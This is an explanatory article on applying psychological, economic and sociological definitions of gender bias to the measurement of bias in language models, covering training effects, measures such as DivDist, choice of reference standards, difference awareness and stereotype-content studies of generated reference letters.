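# Using social-science definitions of gender bias to measure bias in language models

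## What gender bias is and how a language model works

Gender bias is most commonly defined as systematic unequal treatment of people because of their gender. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have long disagreed about what that covers and how to detect it. Since about 2015, a growing number of computer scientists have also looked for gender bias in software that processes language, and much of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers do not always use the term in the same way. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and found that many used a narrow definition, which covers only one of the ways gender bias appears in language.

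### Sex, gender and the parts of bias

The World Health Organization's guide *Gender and health* (2021) defines sex as biological: chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. It defines gender as the norms, roles and relations that a society attaches to being a woman or a man, which vary between societies and change over time. For example, whether someone can become pregnant depends on sex, while the expectation that a mother, but not a father, will give up her job is part of gender. A language model's only evidence of gender is words, such as a name, a pronoun or a noun like "waitress", and these signals are imprecise. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in German. Most studies also allow for only two genders, which Stańczak and Augenstein count among the field's main failings.

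Social psychologists divide bias into what people think (stereotypes), feel (prejudice) and do (discrimination), as the social psychologist Susan Fiske explains in Noba's textbook chapter *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like or ought to be like, such as the belief that women are gentle. Prejudice is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of people because of their group, as when an interviewer has a low opinion of a candidate because she is a woman. Discrimination is treating people differently because of their group. OpenStax's *Prejudice and Discrimination* gives the example of the psychologist Mary Calkins, who met every requirement for a PhD at Harvard but was refused one because she was a woman.

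Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination often occur together, but they can also occur separately. An earlier version of Fiske's chapter, Pressbooks' *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, mentions people who react badly to a group without knowing even the common reasons for disliking it, which is prejudice without a stereotype. A clerk who applies an unfair rule may discriminate against women without having any feelings about them. Evidence of one is therefore not evidence of the others, so a study that finds stereotypes in a model's output has not shown discrimination.

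### What each discipline counts as gender bias

Psychologists locate gender bias in a person's beliefs about women and men and evaluations of them. They cannot observe these directly, so they infer them from how far someone agrees with statements on a questionnaire, or how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into categories. A person can be biased in this sense without harming anyone. For example, a man who thinks women cannot do physics is biased even if he never acts on that belief.

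Economists look for bias in decisions, such as job offers or wages. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as treating ostensibly "equal" people differently based solely on their observable identities. Economists therefore compare decisions about people who match on everything that ought to count. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that researchers have to state what they mean by equally qualified. The amount of discrimination a study finds can depend on whether it compares applicants with the same schooling, the same current productivity, or the same ability before schooling.

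Sociologists treat gender as a social arrangement that assigns roles to women and men and ranks them. WHO similarly describes laws, schools, religions and media as upholding gender norms, which often reflect unequal power. On this view, the arrangement itself is biased, whether or not anyone intends it, and a sociologist observes who holds which positions, which rules and customs put them there, and how people talk about them. Small and Pager (2020), in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, argue that organisations and laws can discriminate even where the decisions of the people now in charge make no difference. Their subject is race, but the argument does not depend on it. Small said on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that economists' two standard explanations, by contrast, both require an individual who discriminates.

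The disciplines overlap. Onuchic reviews economic models in which a social norm keeps discrimination going, and Bohren and colleagues, who are economists, set out to measure what Small and Pager had criticised economists for missing.

### From prompt to text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its input is a prompt, the text that a user supplies, and its output is a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) The function first gives each candidate word *v* a score, *z<sub>v</sub>*. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Written out in full, the version in Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, is

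$$P(v \mid p, t_{<i}; \tau) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/\tau)}$$

where *p* is the prompt, *t<sub><i</sub>* is the text generated so far, the sum runs over all candidate words *w*, and *τ* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

Suppose only two words could follow "As a student, she was". "Kind" has a score of 2 and "brilliant" has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "kind" a probability of 73% and "brilliant" 27%. At 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and at 0.2, "kind" has more than 99%. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

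Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce a different letter on every run, and an early "kind" changes the odds for every word after it. A single letter is therefore weak evidence about a model. Gadhia and colleagues, who studied stories about fictional workers, drew 10 or 20 stories per prompt from each of four versions of a model at each of four temperatures, for a total of 19,200 stories. Researchers who can see the probabilities can skip the drawing. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked which sentence in a pair the model rated as more probable, such as one in which Italy is full of lazy people or one in which it is full of diligent people.

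### What training contributes

The scores come from training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its values to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Nobody instructs the model about women and men at this stage, but the text is unbalanced. Counts in *MISGENDERED* (2023) show that masculine pronouns are more common than feminine ones in widely used training corpora, including C4 and the Pile. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares Dolma, an open corpus, with the output of OLMo 7B, a model from the same open project. The gender balance of occupations in the output closely followed the balance in the corpus, except that women appeared even less often.

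Yahia and colleagues traced the process through more than 780 saved copies of models at different points in training, for gender and ten other types of bias. In one small model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply during roughly the first 7% of pre-training, around the time the model was gaining a general command of language. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. This correlation does not prove causation, but it was absent before training, appeared early and held in two separate families of models, which fits the idea that a model acquires stereotypes the same way it acquires grammar.

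A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training makes it more reliable at answering them. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained OLMo 3, a later model family, first on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

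Gadhia and colleagues had each version of OLMo 3 write about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times those for the base model after the instruction stage, and 3.1 times after the final stage. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women were more common in the stories than in the US workforce. Occupational stereotypes remained, though. Across the versions, the odds of a woman were still more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Gadhia and colleagues could not find the source of the shift in the instruction data, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male.

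Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that overall bias scores stayed roughly level through post-training. The two results are probably compatible, because one study counted how many women appear and the other measured how strongly the model favors a stereotype. Post-training could well increase the number of women without weakening the association between women and secretarial work.

Some developers also use reward models, separate models that grade answers during post-training, and these have their own preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports on 16 of them. On a test with pronouns and occupations, six leaned male, four female and six neither way. On a test of stereotyped sentences, 12 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred its opposite.

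To learn whether gender changes what a model writes, researchers use matched pairs. A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for the gender they signal. Gadhia and colleagues combined 15 occupations with two levels of education and two genders, which gives 30 such pairs: a nurse with a degree who is a woman, say, and a nurse with a degree who is a man. If the stories differ consistently over many draws, nothing else in the prompt can explain it. In the base model they did differ a little, and in the women's favour, with a slightly more flattering portrayal of female workers. (The sentences about Italy are not a matched pair in this sense, because they keep the group fixed and change the trait.)

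### Kelly and Joseph

In an invented example, a lecturer asks a language model for reference letters for two students, Kelly and Joseph, who have identical records. The prompts differ only in the name and the pronoun. Both letters rate the student nine out of ten, but the model describes Kelly as kind and Joseph as brilliant. Its developers trained it on text that refers to professors as "he".

Chance could produce this result. If the model gave "kind" a probability of 73% and "brilliant" 27% for both students, gender would make no difference, but the model would still describe Kelly as kind and Joseph as brilliant about one time in five (0.73 × 0.27). So suppose the lecturer runs each prompt several hundred times and the pattern holds.

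A psychologist would look at how the letters portray women and men. Kelly's letter describes her warmth and Joseph's describes his ability, which is a familiar stereotype. Prejudice is harder to find. Both words are praise and the ratings are equal, so nothing in the letters shows a lower overall opinion of Kelly. The psychologist's definition concerns beliefs that somebody holds, and it is not clear that a program holds any, so it is safer to call the letters stereotyped than the program.

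An economist would ask whether two equally qualified students were treated differently because of gender. The students are equally qualified by construction, so there was discrimination if treatment means the letter, whose wording changed with the name, but not if it means the rating. Many economists would rather study an outcome with financial consequences, such as a job offer, so it matters whether employers care about the difference between "kind" and "brilliant". It seems that they can. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024, later draft) reports an experiment in which the wording of letters from a language model accounted for essentially all of the gender gap in hiring managers' judgements.

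A sociologist would start with the professors in the invented training text, and real culture offers plenty of similar material. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a study of feature films from several countries in which women made up 5.9% of the professors and 15.7% of the doctors, but 77.8% of the nurses. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, describes a male-dominated culture that treats the male point of view as the universal standard and the female one as a niche. On this view, letters that keep calling men brilliant help determine who becomes a professor, and therefore how often later texts call professors "he". A sociologist could call this gender bias even if nobody intended it.

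The training text may contain many sentences with "he" next to "professor", but this does not show that those sentences caused the model to write "brilliant" in Joseph's letter. Gadhia and colleagues could not use word counts to explain the shift they found, which is a reason for caution.

The three definitions disagree more when the case changes slightly. If both letters had said "brilliant" but rated Kelly eight and Joseph nine, the economist would find discrimination, the psychologist would suspect prejudice without a stereotype, and the sociologist would want to know whether the pattern extended beyond this one model. If the letters had been identical, the economist would find nothing wrong with how the model treated Kelly and Joseph. But the same model might still write "he" in every story about a professor, which a psychologist would call a stereotype and a sociologist would call part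 of the arrangement. Deciding whether the model writes "he" too often requires a target rate for "she", such as half the time or the share of real professors who are women, and none of the three definitions provides one.

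## Turning a definition of gender bias into a measure

To measure gender bias, researchers state the broad concept, narrow it to a precise definition, choose an operationalisation (a way of turning the definition into something they can count or score), fix a standard of comparison and compute the score. A different choice at a single step can reverse the result. Suppose one model makes 50% of its fictional nurses women, and another makes 88% of them women, which is also the share among real nurses. The first model is unbiased and the second is heavily biased if the standard is equality, but these results are reversed if the standard is the workforce.

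### From the concept to the score

The procedure comes from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call the idea they want to measure a construct, and the way they measure it an operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that computer scientists often treat the two as the same thing, with harmful results. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra care. The construct was a patient's need for care, which the developers operationalised as the cost of care. But Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their care had cost less. Black patients made up only 18% of the patients one such program selected.

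*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which specifies what to look for and how that relates to the background concept. The instruments are the tools used to look for it, such as instructions for annotators or a scoring rule, and the measurements are the numbers they produce.

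Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. They narrow it by picking three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and using research on language to find patterns in demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The amount of demeaning text is the number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. They choose what to count before asking who should count it. Linguists are good at identifying patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably cheapest but may need more training.

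Wallach and colleagues keep the definition separate from the instruments partly because most people can argue about a definition but not about code. For instance, a disabled reader might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". She could hardly make that objection if she had only the scoring software.

For the fictional nurses, the background concept is gender bias. The definition might be a tendency to make nurses women more often than some standard when the prompt leaves their gender open. The operationalisation is to request 100 stories about a nurse and count those in which the nurse is "she". This count needs rules for stories that call the nurse "they" and for stories with two nurses. A count of 97 means little until someone decides what it should have been. The example of demeaning text does not need this step because the right amount is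 presumably none, but the right number of female nurses is less obvious.

One construct can also have many operationalisations. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (natural language processing, the field that builds language software), van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) describe four common tests of gender bias:

- One test uses the lists of numbers with which a program represents words, and checks whether an occupation lies closer to male words or to female ones.
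- CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of two sentences, such as one about a discovery nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist and the same sentence about a male one.
- A test adapted from a dataset called STS-B checks whether a model rates "a nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking".
- WinoBias asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about, say, a secretary and a physician.

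The four measures may measure different things, even though all are called measures of gender bias. Each needs separate validity tests to check whether it captures its construct.

Psychological tests are also hard to apply to language models because psychologists designed them for people. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a researcher who borrows one has to decide what replaces the human test-taker. It could be a base model, a post-trained version of it, or a finished product with its own instructions. Wallach and colleagues warn against transferring human tests to AI systems without first considering what the tests would measure in them.

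### How often researchers define bias

Much of the research on bias in language technology does not define bias. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read all 146 papers they knew of on the subject. In 16% of them, the reason for studying bias was vague or missing. In 32% there was no apparent concern with whether the systems' behaviour was right or wrong, and many of these papers focused on accuracy instead.

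The stated reasons also often did not match the measurements. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, which occur when a system distributes jobs, loans or other resources unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some authors justified studying stereotypes in word representations by saying that these stereotypes might affect CV screening, but did not check whether they did. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers draw on work outside computing about language and social hierarchy. They also recommended that researchers explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and engage with the people the technology affects.

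The advice seems to have had a limited effect. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers, 151 of which studied gender, from ten years of leading conferences. They found no working definition of bias in 155 of the 189 papers (82%). Of these, 61 gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man, and 94 treated bias purely mathematically. Some of these papers predate the 2020 survey, but they found only three later ones that gave a definition and cited the survey's advice. "Gender" often goes undefined too. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech technology and found that 73.8% did not define gender and 80.4% did not distinguish it from sex.

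A formula cannot replace a definition, because it can hide a disagreement about values. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer called it fair because a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both conditions when the groups' actual rates of reoffending differ. The two sides argued in mathematical terms, but they disagreed about which kind of fairness matters more. People without mathematical training had little chance to join in.

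Researchers need to say which definition of gender bias they are using, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether two studies reached conflicting conclusions about a model or measured different things. They do not all need to use the same definition. Van der Wal and colleagues note that psychologists keep learning about intelligence without agreeing on what it is.

### DivDist, a measure with an explicit standard

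Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, followed all of these steps to build DivDist, short for "divergence between distributions". They took two principles from social science. The first is that bias concerns how strongly a concept, such as "scientist", is associated with different social groups. The second is that bias must be systematic, so a single remark about one person does not count.

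Bommasani and Liang also say that bias is relative, which they think earlier measures of bias in language technology had neglected. A translation program that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training text is unbiased relative to that text, but it may well be biased relative to society. They therefore define social bias as the gap between the associations a researcher observes and a set of reference associations that the researcher has to state.

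The calculation starts with the strength of association, SoA, between a concept *T* and each group *G<sub>j</sub>*. For text, this can be the number of passages about nurses in which the nurse is a woman, and the number in which the nurse is a man. Dividing each strength by the total gives the groups' shares:

$$p_j = \frac{\mathrm{SoA}(T, G_j)}{\sum_{i}\mathrm{SoA}(T, G_i)}$$

The score is the distance between these shares and the reference shares, *p*<sub>0,*j*</sub>. By default, DivDist adds up the absolute differences:

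$$\text{bias} = \sum_{j} \left| p_j - p_{0,j} \right|$$

For 97 female and 3 male nurses, the shares are 0.97 and 0.03. If the reference is equal shares, the score is |0.97 − 0.5| + |0.03 − 0.5| = 0.94. With two groups and an equal reference, the formula simplifies to (*x* − *y*)/(*x* + *y*), where *x* is the larger count and *y* the smaller. Several older measures subtract one association from the other, so they are special cases of DivDist apart from their scale. The absolute values discard the direction of the bias. If the reference is 88% women, models with 79% and 97% women both score 0.18, so a researcher who wants to know which gender is over-represented has to keep the sign.

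Bommasani and Liang kept the sign when they compared the gender shares of eight occupations in English Wikipedia with an equal split. Their scale runs from −0.5 (always a man) to 0.5 (always a woman). Nurses scored 0.373 when people judged the passages, but 0.097 when a program looked for gendered words in passages that mentioned nurses. These scores correspond to about 87% women and about 60% women. The two methods put the eight occupations in nearly the same order, so either would do for ranking them. But someone who saw only the program's score would think that Wikipedia's nurses were not far from balanced.

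The choice of measure also affects whether a remedy appears to work. Bommasani and Liang examined eight published attempts to remove bias from word representations, four of which concerned gender. All eight reduced bias on their developers' measures, but three of the four gender methods increased it on DivDist. In two of those three cases, they traced the disagreement to the developers' measure, which added a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other, and so could not show which was larger.

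The reference can also be a model's training text instead of society. Bommasani and Liang compared GPT-2, a model from 2019, with its training text. They found stronger gender associations in the model's internal representations than in that text, but slightly weaker ones in 250,000 texts that the model had generated. They tested only eight occupations in one old model, which is a weak basis for generalising. Even for GPT-2, though, whether training amplifies bias evidently depends on whether one measures the model's internal representations or its output.

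DivDist became the default bias measure in HELM, a large public comparison of language models. Bommasani and Liang (2024) chose not to explain in the published version of the paper how to train a model to score well on it, because they doubted that this would make the technology less harmful.

### Equal shares, labour statistics or human judgement

DivDist requires a reference but leaves the choice to the researcher. The usual candidates for occupations are equal shares, the real workforce and what people believe about the workforce. Suppose a model writes "she" for 97 of 100 nurses, 88% of real nurses are women, and survey respondents guess 92%. (All three numbers are invented.)

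| Standard of comparison | Expected share of "she" | Model's excess | DivDist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 47 points | 0.94 |
| Labour statistics | 88% | 9 points | 0.18 |
| Human judgement | 92% | 5 points | 0.10 |

Of the 47 points, 38 are the imbalance among real nurses (88 − 50), 4 are the respondents' exaggeration of that imbalance (92 − 88), and 5 are the model's further exaggeration (97 − 92). A study that reports all three results can distinguish a model that reproduces the workforce's imbalance from one that exaggerates it. The 5 points are uncertain, because a 95% confidence interval for 97 out of 100 runs from about 92% to 99%. The model may therefore be no more stereotyped than the respondents.

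Equal shares need no outside data, and they do not carry past inequality into new text. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them to test six models in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked the models which of 26 emotions the person felt. They defined an unbiased model as one that assigns each emotion equally often to women and men. They argued that no objective figures exist for how emotions differ by gender, and that equal shares give one clear baseline for all 26. They stressed that this was a way of measuring, not a claim about how women and men express emotion. Of the 155 comparisons between women and men, only 4 were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

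Equality is a natural standard here because the descriptions in each pair differ only in gender. It is harder to justify for a prompt about a nurse that mentions no gender, because there is no obvious reason why a model that ignored stereotypes would make 50% of the nurses women. An even split would also mislead anyone who took the stories as a picture of nursing, and it excludes people who are neither women nor men.

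Labour statistics avoid the false impression, and anyone can check them. Malik (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Gender and Racial Stereotypes*, used them as the main basis for a standard. Three annotators labelled 99 occupations as male, female or neutral, using grammar for words such as "waitress" and census data and similar sources for the rest. A model's bias score was the proportion of occupations it labelled differently from the annotators. GPT-3.5 scored 0.07, and Flan-T5, an older kind of model, scored 0.67.

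Setting such a standard takes a lot of judgement. For Malik's labels, annotators classed technicians as male and hairdressers as female, but nurses as neutral. A model would therefore count as biased if it called technicians neutral, but not if it called nurses neutral.

Statistics also have to cover the right population. The share of women among nurses differs between countries and changes over time, and no country's figures are the obvious choice for a model used worldwide. Even within one country, the people in a text may not be typical of their occupation. Most librarians in the United States are women, but the librarians in Wikipedia are more often men. Bommasani and Liang attribute this to Wikipedia mostly covering people in senior posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, who have historically been men.

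Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection. Workforce statistics partly reflect discrimination, because barriers once kept women out of some occupations. A model that reproduces these statistics exposes its users to the same pattern. Adults may adopt the stereotype or find it confirmed, and children may change their interests and eventually their choice of job. This is a good argument against using workforce statistics as the target for stories or careers advice. It is much weaker when a user asks how many nurses are women, because the workforce statistic is then the correct answer.

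Human judgement is the natural standard for testing whether a model reproduces what people believe. Kotek and colleagues tested this with ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". They wrote 15 such scenarios, varied the pronoun and the order of the occupations, and asked four models from 2023 who was late, three times per sentence. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The models pointed out the ambiguity in only 5% of their answers. When a sentence named Mary as the doctor and John as the nurse, they matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time, so an inability to handle unusual combinations does not explain their answers to the ambiguous sentences.

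Kotek and colleagues then compared the choices with published ratings of how male or female people consider each occupation, and with US employment figures. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when two lists rank everything in the same order. For "he", the correlation was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46. They concluded that the models' choices match people's beliefs more closely than the facts. This is plausible for "he", but the difference for "she" is too small to be much evidence. Kendall's tau also compares only the order of the occupations, so a model could rank them exactly as people do and still exaggerate the differences between them.

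For that reason, Kotek and colleagues also looked at how often the models chose each occupation. When the pronoun was "she", the models chose female-dominated occupations more often than the standards predicted and male-dominated ones less often. There was no parallel effect for "he". The researchers interpret this as the models amplifying stereotypes about women.

That interpretation needs some care, because the share of nurses who are women is not the same as the probability that "she" refers to the nurse. Suppose 88% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women. Someone who knew nothing else would put the probability that "she" is the nurse at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.40), or 69%. If asked to name one person, they would name the nurse every time. Some of the apparent amplification could therefore come from asking for a single answer. This probably does not explain all of it, since the same reasoning applies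 to "he", where the effect did not appear.

Human judgement is a flawed standard because people are biased too. If respondents guessed 97%, the model in the table would show no excess over their guess, even though it would still exceed the real share by 9 points. The result also depends on who answers the survey and how the question is worded. Human judgement can therefore be used to test whether a model is more stereotyped than people are, but it is a poor target for how a model should behave.

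Two studies that use different standards for bias can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Gadhia and colleagues found that in most occupations OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than expected from their share of the US workforce. Measured against labour statistics, the model overrepresents women in those occupations. If the standard is equal shares, the same result is an improvement in occupations where women are a minority, but a step in the wrong direction in nursing, where most workers are women.

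### Differences that a model should recognise

The prompt sometimes determines which standard applies. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) divides tests of bias into three kinds. Descriptive tests cover the world as it is, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative tests cover what ought to happen, such as whether an employer should make more effort to hire a certain group. Correlation tests, such as having a model complete "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The stories about nurses are a test of this last kind, which is why it is so hard to choose between 50% and 88%. If the prompt asked for a realistic sample of American nurses, labour statistics would be the obvious standard.

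For some questions, treating women and men alike is a mistake. The American military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for both sexes is wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that software for detecting heart conditions has to take a patient's sex into account. But Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 existing tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 contained tasks on which a model could score perfectly by ignoring group differences. They suggest this is partly because it is easy to swap the group in a prompt and check whether the output changes.

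They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Two scores summarise the answers:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On questions where the groups differ, *A* is the number of correct answers, *B* is the number that pick the wrong group, and *C* is the number that say there is no difference. On questions where the groups should be treated alike, *D* and *E* count the answers that pick one group or the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. It gets 700 of the first kind right and wrongly picks a group on 100 of the second. Its difference awareness is 700/1,000 = 0.70, and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 100) = 0.875. A model that always answered "no difference" would score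 as perfectly fair on a test of equal treatment, but its difference awareness would be zero.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased mostly made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences also led models to draw distinctions where there should be none. These scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they do not show how large the problem is for gender alone.

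A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), suggests an explanation. Models can often identify the relevant differences, it argues, but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. When ten models were prompted to work out which group differences mattered before deciding, they did significantly better on four sets of tests. This fits the explanation, but one might expect the same improvement from any prompt that directs a model to look for differences. It is more informative to check whether models given the two-stage prompt avoid inventing differences.

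The main difficulty with difference awareness is that people disagree about which differences should count. Some questions have factual answers, such as who is subject to the draft under the law or what share of workers in an occupation are women. But whether employers should make a special effort to recruit women is a political question, and marking one answer as correct means taking a side. Wang and colleagues therefore state the values behind each normative test, let users leave out tests whose values they reject, and advise against averaging the eight scores into one.

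## Measuring the content of gender stereotypes

Counting the female nurses in a model's output shows how often the model writes about women in that job, but not how it describes them. To measure the descriptions, a researcher has to decide which traits to score. English has thousands of words for traits, and a search through all of them would turn up some that are applied more often to one gender by chance. Psychological theories narrow the search by predicting which traits differ between descriptions of women and men, and in which direction.

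### Warmth, competence and the division of labour

Susan Fiske and three colleagues proposed the stereotype content model in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). According to this theory, people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and is able to act on those intentions (competence). People judge groups in the same way, so stereotypes of very different groups should vary mainly along these two dimensions.

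The model also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with others as cold. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* found both patterns among Chinese undergraduates, with correlations of 0.81 between a group's status and its perceived competence and −0.77 between competition and warmth.

Many stereotypes, including the common ones about women, combine positive and negative traits. According to *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups*, people see housewives as warm but incompetent, and like them without respecting them (a pattern related to benevolent sexism). They see career women as competent but cold, and respect them without liking them. A measure that scored descriptions only as positive or negative would miss the difference between warmth and competence, because it would score both "kind" and "brilliant" as positive.

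Other psychologists use a similar pair of dimensions, agency and communion. Agency covers assertion and achievement, which gender stereotypes assign to men, and communion covers care and connection, which they assign to women. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) treats communion as equivalent to warmth and agency as equivalent to competence, but the pairs match only loosely. Competence includes both ability and assertiveness, so a letter that calls a woman brilliant but never mentions leadership could score high on competence and low on agency.

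The psychologist Alice Eagly's social role theory explains why these traits became attached to gender. People see women doing most of the caring work and men holding most positions of authority. They conclude that women are caring and men assertive by nature, although anyone in those roles needs these traits. The stereotypes should therefore change when the division of labour does. *The Effects of Occupational Status and Sex-Typed Jobs* points out that the stereotype content model is more general, because it uses status and competition to explain stereotypes of any group.

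Both theories predict that women will be stereotyped as warm and men as capable or assertive, so finding this pattern in a model's output does not favour either theory. Nor does it show that their explanations apply to the model, which has not competed with people or observed them at work. The list of traits to score is the easiest part to apply to language models.

### What women are like and what they ought to be like

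A descriptive stereotype is a belief about what women are like, and a prescriptive stereotype is a belief about what they ought to be like. Someone who merely believes that women are gentle will be surprised by a blunt woman, but someone who believes that women should be gentle may punish her for breaking a rule, by disliking her or refusing to promote her. Eagly and Steven Karau's role congruity theory applies similar reasoning to leadership. People picture leaders with masculine traits, so they underrate women who lead or want to lead.

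Most tests of language models cover only descriptive stereotypes. A letter that calls Kelly kind does not show what the model would write if Kelly were blunt. To find out, a researcher could describe a woman and a man who behave equally assertively and ask the model how likeable they are, or whether to promote them. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) suggest that future work run a similar test on a model's internal representations, by putting a woman's name in a sentence about success in a male-dominated field and checking for the penalty that psychologists have found in people.

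### Counting words in reference letters

The simplest way to score traits is to count words from a dictionary. Gandalf Nicolas, Xuechunzi Bai and Fiske compiled one that many of these studies use. They started with terms from the psychological literature, then found more using WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. Each word has a dimension and a direction, so "friendliness" counts as high sociability and "inefficient" as low ability.

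Researchers often compare the counts with an odds ratio. Suppose a model writes letters about women and men, and a program finds 1,000 trait words in each set. (All the counts are invented.)

| | Communal words | Other trait words | Odds of a communal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters about men | 200 | 800 | 200/800 = 0.25 |
| Letters about women | 300 | 700 | 300/700 = 0.43 |

$$\text{OR} = \frac{200/800}{300/700} \approx 0.58$$

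A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that communal words are more typical of the women's letters. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.72 if every word is treated as an independent observation. Words in the same letter are not independent, however, since one letter can contain "kind" five times. Computing a score for each letter and comparing the scores is safer.

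In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) first had ChatGPT write 120 reference letters from only a name, gender, age and occupation. The letters for men used more agentic words (odds ratio, men to women, 1.18) and fewer communal ones (0.91). These differences are in the stereotyped direction but small, and 120 letters are too few to support firm conclusions.

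For the main experiment, they took biographies from Wikipedia, swapped the names and genders, and generated 6,028 letters with ChatGPT and 4,228 with Alpaca, an open model. They trained a second program on examples written by ChatGPT and used it to label each sentence as agentic or communal. They then compared the average percentage of agentic sentences in letters about men and women using a *t* statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. The statistic was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

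With thousands of letters, however, even a modest difference gives a large *t*. If about half of the letters were about women, both values correspond to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Differences of this size are real, but many pairs of one letter about a woman and one about a man would show the opposite pattern.

Wan and colleagues also looked separately at the sentences that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters about women, these invented sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole. In its letters about men, they were no more agentic than the letters as a whole, but they were more positive and more formal. A model may therefore rely on stereotypes most when it has to invent details, so a lecturer who supplies more facts about Kelly might get a fairer letter.

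### Newer models and other kinds of text

Results for systems newer than the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Alpaca are mixed. According to *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark by Wan and Kai-Wei Chang found imbalances between agentic and communal language even in the largest models. But *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in German résumés from several families of models and found no general difference between women and men.

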